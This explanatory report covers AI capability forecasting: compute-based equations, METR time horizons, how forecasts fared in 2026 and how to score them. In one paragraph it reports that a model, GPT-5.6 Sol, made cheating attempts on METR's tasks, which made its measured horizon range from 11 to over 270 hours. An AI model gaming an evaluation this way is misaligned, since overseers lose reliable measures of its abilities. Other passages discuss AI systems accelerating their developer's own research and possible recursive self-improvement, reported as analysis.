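Yet the best ECI score kept rising by 14 points a year through June 2026. Either reinforcement learning gives better returns than Ord estimated, or other improvements sustained the pace. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the estimate. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts without full scales, and those slopes describe early methods. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one, though the experiments used much less compute than OpenAI did. Better methods are the most likely reason that fast progress continued, but there is too little data to say how much they contributed.

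### An equation with three kinds of compute

To include all three kinds of compute, replace the single term k ln F with three:

C = k_P ln P + k_R ln(1 + R/R₀) + k_I ln(I/I₀) + b

P is pre-training compute, R is compute for reinforcement learning, and I is the compute used per answer. R₀ and I₀ are fixed reference amounts. Adding 1 inside the second logarithm makes that term zero for a model without reinforcement learning, where ln R would be minus infinity. When R is much larger than R₀, a tenfold increase in R adds about 2.30 × k_R. Other post-training, such as training on written examples, can have its own term if there is enough data to estimate it.

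Ord's exchange rates imply that k_I is two-thirds of k_P and k_R is one-third. With k_P at 4.0 ECI points, k_I is 2.7 and k_R is 1.3. As a rough check, o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, which should add 3.1 points. o3 actually leads by 4.4 points, but the two models may also differ in other ways.

The coefficients should vary. Shen and colleagues' results suggest letting k_R increase with the amount of pre-training text, and k_I should probably increase with R. How much progress is credited to each change then depends on the order in which an analyst counts the changes, as it does when a new method changes k. A simple version with fixed coefficients is still useful for testing how much the missing compute could matter.

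| Quantity | How to calculate it | Public data |
|---|---|---|
| P | 6 × active parameters × training tokens | Good for many open models, mostly guesses for closed ones |
| R | Operations used to generate attempts and learn from them | Estimates for a few open models |
| I | About 2 × active parameters × tokens processed per answer | Token counts from some evaluators, but few parameter counts for closed models |

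R is the hardest to find. Even for DeepSeek's models, the best-documented case, estimates differ widely. Epoch AI puts R1's reinforcement learning at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of pre-training. Khatri and colleagues give 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of pre-training, for R1-Zero, a related model that DeepSeek trained without first giving it worked examples. At 40% utilisation, those chip-hours amount to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The difference in training between the two models may not explain this fourfold gap.

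Small values of R can also mislead. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scores about as well as R1, although its reinforcement learning took only about 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of its base model's pre-training. Reinforcement learning for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took less than 10²⁰ FLOP. Both developers first trained their models on worked solutions from other reasoning models, so much of the relevant compute was spent on those other models. A regression that ignored this would underestimate k_R.

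Public models provide too few values of R to estimate all three coefficients. It is better to take k_P from model families, measure k_I by running the same model at several effort settings, and try a range of values for k_R. Developers who save checkpoints during reinforcement learning could measure k_R directly.

### Comparing models at equal inference cost

An analyst who doesn't know P or R can still remove the effect of longer thinking. The analyst runs each model on the same questions at several effort settings and records the score and cost of each run. Plotting the log-odds of the score against the logarithm of cost gives a curve for each model, and the analyst can compare these curves at the same cost.

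Differences in inference spending can account for the entire gap between two models' scores. By Ord's rule of thumb, 100 times more inference takes a reasoning model from 20% to 80%, so ten times more takes it from 50% to 80%. Suppose an old model scores 50% at $1 a question and a new one scores 80% at $10. The rule predicts that they would score the same at equal cost.

The same curves show how much cheaper it has become to reach a given score. On OpenAI's charts, o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens. But token prices differ between models. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Token use fell almost ninefold, but Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell only about threefold, because OpenAI charges more per token for GPT-5.2. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about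 fivefold a year, at the lower end of Epoch AI's rough estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

Price is a practical measure for closed models, but it also reflects profit margins, discounts and cheaper chips. For open models, operations per answer are better because they reflect only changes in the models. Either measure should include failed attempts and any extra answers the evaluator generated before choosing one.

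Reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that earlier models could not do at any price, so there is sometimes no common score at which to compare their costs. The analyst can still fix several budgets, such as $0.10, $1 and $10 a question, and track the best score at each. If the best score rises faster at the highest budget than at the lower ones, part of the headline trend comes from spending more on each answer.

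## Forecasting with the joined model and testing the forecasts

The simplest forecast of AI capability extends a line through past results. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* does this with METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that agents complete half the time. If the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, as it has on average since 2019, it will reach one month of human work (167 hours) by the end of 2029. If it keeps doubling every four months, the rate since 2024, it will reach that length by the end of 2027.

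An analyst can draw such a line without compute figures or theory. But the line can't show what would happen if developers added chips more slowly, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts they will. To estimate that, the analyst has to forecast compute and recipes and convert them into capability.

### From compute growth to the time horizon

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker derived such a conversion in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Let H be the time horizon, F training compute, and X the compute a developer uses for experiments. A is the factor by which better methods multiply training compute, so AF is effective compute. The horizon depends on effective compute alone:

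H = constant × (AF)^η

A 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by η%. If growth means the yearly change in a quantity's natural logarithm, then

growth of H = η × (growth of A + growth of F)

For the growth of A, they borrow a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = constant × A^(1−β) × X^λ

A higher λ means that experiments speed up discovery more, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by A gives

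growth of A = constant × X^λ/A^β

If X^λ rises faster than A^β, discovery speeds up until A^β catches up. If it rises more slowly, discovery slows down. Growth therefore settles at the rate that keeps the two in step:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of X

At recent growth rates, A closes half the gap to this steady rate within months. The last assumption is that training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate, g, as the developer's total research compute. Then

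growth of H = η(1 + λ/β) × g

If η, λ and β are constant, the horizon's logarithmic growth rate is proportional to that of compute. A horizon that doubles every seven months has a logarithmic growth rate of 1.19 a year, which means it grows 3.3-fold a year. Suppose compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, which halves its logarithmic rate. The horizon's rate then halves too, to 0.59, so the horizon grows 1.8-fold a year and doubles every 14 months. Growing from 3 hours to 167 hours takes 5.8 doublings, which would take 81 months at the slower rate instead of 41.

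A forecast doesn't require separate values for η, λ and β. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker divided past horizon growth by past compute growth and applied the ratio to projected compute growth. They used only OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, estimating its research compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's spending data. For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, then assumed that spending would continue to grow at the 2029–2030 rate and that computation per dollar would keep improving as before.

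On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they require is still to come when the slowdown begins. The assumed slowdown is sharp. Growth that would take one to two years from the start of 2028 at the old pace takes five to six instead, so the growth rate must fall to well under half its past rate.

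### The check on two model families

A is fixed within a model family. If the joined model is right, ln H should rise linearly with ln F, with the same slope in every family. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores.

They fitted one slope to all 30 data points but gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after removing the starting levels (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, the team then replaced each model's compute with the least compute that would reach the same loss under the Chinchilla formula. This raised the shared-slope R² to 0.949.

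The adjusted data give an η of 0.454. Under Ho and colleagues' formula linking capability to the time horizon, η equals 3.69 × k. Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives an η of 0.44, almost the same value, but the average k of 0.168 gives 0.62. The choice of model families may therefore make the 0.454 estimate too low.

A low η lowers the team's estimate of algorithmic progress, which is 3.5-fold a year with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37. With an η of 0.62, the same calculation gives about 1.8-fold a year. The forecast delays don't change, because they depend only on the ratio of past growth rates.

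### Objections to proportional growth

We can't tell from steady past growth what a change in growth would do, because a model in which compute had no effect could have fitted the record just as well. The Llama and Qwen results are evidence that compute does have an effect, but they cover only training compute. With an η of 0.454 and compute growing fourfold a year, training compute directly accounts for 0.63 of the 1.19 yearly growth in ln H. The rest comes from better methods, and the model simply assumes that these depend on experimental compute.

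The next table shows how much this assumption matters if compute growth halves.

| What drives better methods | Fall in horizon growth | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone | 50% | 14 months |
| Experimental compute and human researchers | About 45% | 13 months |
| Neither, so progress continues at its old rate | 26% | 9.5 months |

In the middle row, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker respond to the objection that they left out researchers. They assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year and that a given percentage increase in staff helps twice as much as the same percentage increase in experimental compute. They add that their original result holds if hiring slows along with compute growth, which they think is likely because the same investors pay for both.

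The model's omission of research by AI systems is more serious. The team states that the model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep improving their own software without needing more chips. Under the formula behind the middle row, if AI agents raised the growth of research labour from 1.6-fold to about 6.7-fold a year, the horizon would grow as fast as before even with compute growth halved.

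Evidence from one company suggests that AI labour already matters this much. METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as measured by Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

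The proportional model can explain a 1.9-fold speed-up only if compute growth rose from, say, fourfold to 14-fold a year. Experimental compute may have grown faster than training compute, and METR's quoted statement doesn't rule this out. But METR's best guess, reported by Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI for research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders can't check it.

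Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also acknowledge that two model families are not decisive evidence and that the trend may not stay linear. When they let η fall as compute rises, the fit improved slightly, to an R² of 0.972, and the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. The delays that the main forecasts attribute to a slowdown are therefore too short if returns to compute diminish, and too long if returns increase.

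### A tenfold cut in compute

A sudden cut in compute has to be modelled differently from slower growth. In the equation above, dividing F by ten immediately divides the horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8, but a company that loses chips still has its best model and can keep improving it.

A rival calculation avoids this error by treating effective compute as a stock, Z, that training adds to. It uses a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI research might become automated. If T is the number of training operations per year and S is software efficiency, then

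dZ/dt = S × T

Cutting T slows the growth of Z but doesn't reduce Z itself. Just after a tenfold cut, Z grows a tenth as fast. Growth then partly recovers, because better software makes each remaining operation more valuable, and levels off once Z is growing as fast as S.

A simplified version, with the research equation used above, gives the size of the lasting slowdown, N. Assume that experimental compute also falls tenfold and that compute stays constant after the cut. In the settled state, the growth rate equals S × T/Z. At the same Z, the company with a tenth of the compute must therefore have software that is 10/N times better. It has already found more of the easy ideas, which slows it further:

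N = 10^λ × (10/N)^β, and therefore N = 10^((λ + β)/(1 + β))

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.8, for example, N is 6. The full simulation also gives a median of about 6, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. This slowdown is relative to a company whose compute is frozen at the higher level, not one whose compute keeps growing. The simulation treats AI progress as one continuous training run, so it underestimates the time lost by a company that has to train a new model from scratch.

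### How forecasts fared in 2026

Results from 2026 can't yet show whether compute slowdowns have the predicted effect, because Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast and the plain trend predicted nearly the same horizons for that year. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, and the forecast stays close to the trend until about 2028.

METR's measurements also became too imprecise to distinguish faster trends from slower ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Starting at GPT-5's 3 hours, a horizon that doubled every seven months would reach 5.4 hours by February, and one that doubled every four months would reach 8.5 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which includes both predictions.

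The problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31 but had measured human times for only five of the 31. In May it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described such capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

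Cheating by the model made forecasts even harder to test. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in June was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, and they varied so widely that a forecaster could have claimed success with almost any prediction.

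Even when time horizons are measured accurately, equal proportional increases can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the long-run trend came from progress through this easier range, so continuing the trend to longer tasks requires ability to improve faster.

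Capability indices give a clearer test. Ho and colleagues extended the trend from September 2024, and their forecast was slightly too low, probably because every model that set a record after that date was a reasoning model. A forecast from pre-training compute would probably have been too low as well.

Their trend of 0.55 units a year also underpredicted progress in 2026. Extended from GPT-5 and converted to ECI points, it predicts a record of about 166.5 for early November 2026, with a range of 163.5 to 170 from the 95% interval for the slope. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which puts the forecast about half a year behind. The range is too narrow for a prediction interval because it leaves out the scatter of individual models around the line.

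The same extrapolation reaches 4.4 units by October 2028, which Ho and colleagues translate into a time horizon of 17 weeks. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours at 4.4 units. That is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 calendar weeks of 168 hours, so the published figure appears to use calendar weeks. Checking the forecast in 2028 will first require establishing which kind of week it uses.

Other forecasters expected the pace to change. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. The best ECI scores showed no slowdown by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only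 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2. Data from public models alone could support the view that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, so the conclusion depends partly on unreleased models.

Progress on real work may look different from progress on METR's tasks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon of OpenAI's internal agents at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates on research tasks for March and October. A curve through the two rates for each month, using log-odds and the middle of each time range, gives rough horizons:

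| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% reliability | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% reliability | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% reliability, the implied horizon doubled every five months, close to METR's trend, though it was far shorter than on METR's tasks. At 80%, it would take 19 months to double, which supports Naam. The 80% figures are uncertain because they extend each curve well beyond its two data points. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some progress.

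### A prediction without its yardstick

After Aaron Scher published an estimate of catch-up progress in December 2025, he and a critic who commented on it each predicted the least training compute a model would need to score 65 on Artificial Analysis's index by 29 September 2026. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. The critic predicted about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a reduction of about 13-fold, assuming the index would behave regularly.

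Scher and the critic were using version 3.0 of the index, an average of ten benchmarks. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced it with version 4.0, and VentureBeat reported that the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the best model, Claude Opus 5, a score of 63. The September revisions lowered the leaders' scores further. Taken literally, the prediction then required a higher score than the best models in the world had reached.

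Published results can't settle the original question either, because Artificial Analysis no longer reports three of the version 3.0 tests (MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025) and has replaced two others, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. An analyst could rerun the old tests on every cheaply trained open model released before the deadline, but the firm has also changed some of the AI models that grade answers, so the new scores might not match the old scale exactly.

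The analyst would then need training compute for each candidate. Simon Willison noted in August 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the index, one point below two far larger models. It would probably pass 65 on the old scale, but a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. If it uses all 27 billion parameters on every token, 3 × 10²³ FLOP is enough for only 1.9 trillion training tokens under the 6ND rule. Training it on as much text as Llama 3.1 405B would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above both forecasters' 80% intervals. The predictions therefore remain unresolved.

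A better prediction would specify the index version, its tests and who will rerun them if the publisher stops. It would also specify the source of the compute estimates and what happens if no estimate exists.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast that uses compute should beat a plain time trend fitted to the same data. The comparison is

skill = 1 − (average error of the model/average error of the trend)

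A positive value means the compute data improved the forecast. The analyst should repeat the test from many cut-off dates, because a single date can make either method look better than it is. Errors in the time horizon are best measured in logarithms, or as the number of months by which the forecast was early or late. Fithian's results suggest an alternative: predict the chance of success on each task and score those probabilities. This avoids treating every tenfold increase in the horizon as equally hard.

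A forecast from inputs can fail because the developer used a different amount of compute than forecast or because the conversion from compute into capability was wrong. To separate the two, the analyst can rerun the forecast with the compute the developer actually used. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's web app makes this easy because it converts any compute path into a time-horizon path. Comparing developers whose compute grows at different rates could test proportionality before 2028.

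Stated intervals should be checked separately. About 80% of outcomes should fall inside 80% intervals, but testing this takes many forecasts. If a forecaster's intervals cover only half of outcomes in the long run, ten independent forecasts would still contain six or more of the outcomes 38% of the time. Forecasts for models released in the same year aren't independent, so they provide even less evidence.

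Very wide intervals can achieve good coverage while being uninformative. The interval score penalises both width and misses. For an 80% interval, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, and lower is better. The table gives the scores for the two catch-up predictions, measured in orders of magnitude, under two possible outcomes.

| Forecaster | 80% interval, in FLOP | Score if the answer is 3 × 10²³ | Score if the answer is 2 × 10²⁴ |
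|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| The critic | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 1.2 | 4.2 |

The critic's narrower interval wins if the answer is close to the centre and loses badly if progress was slow.
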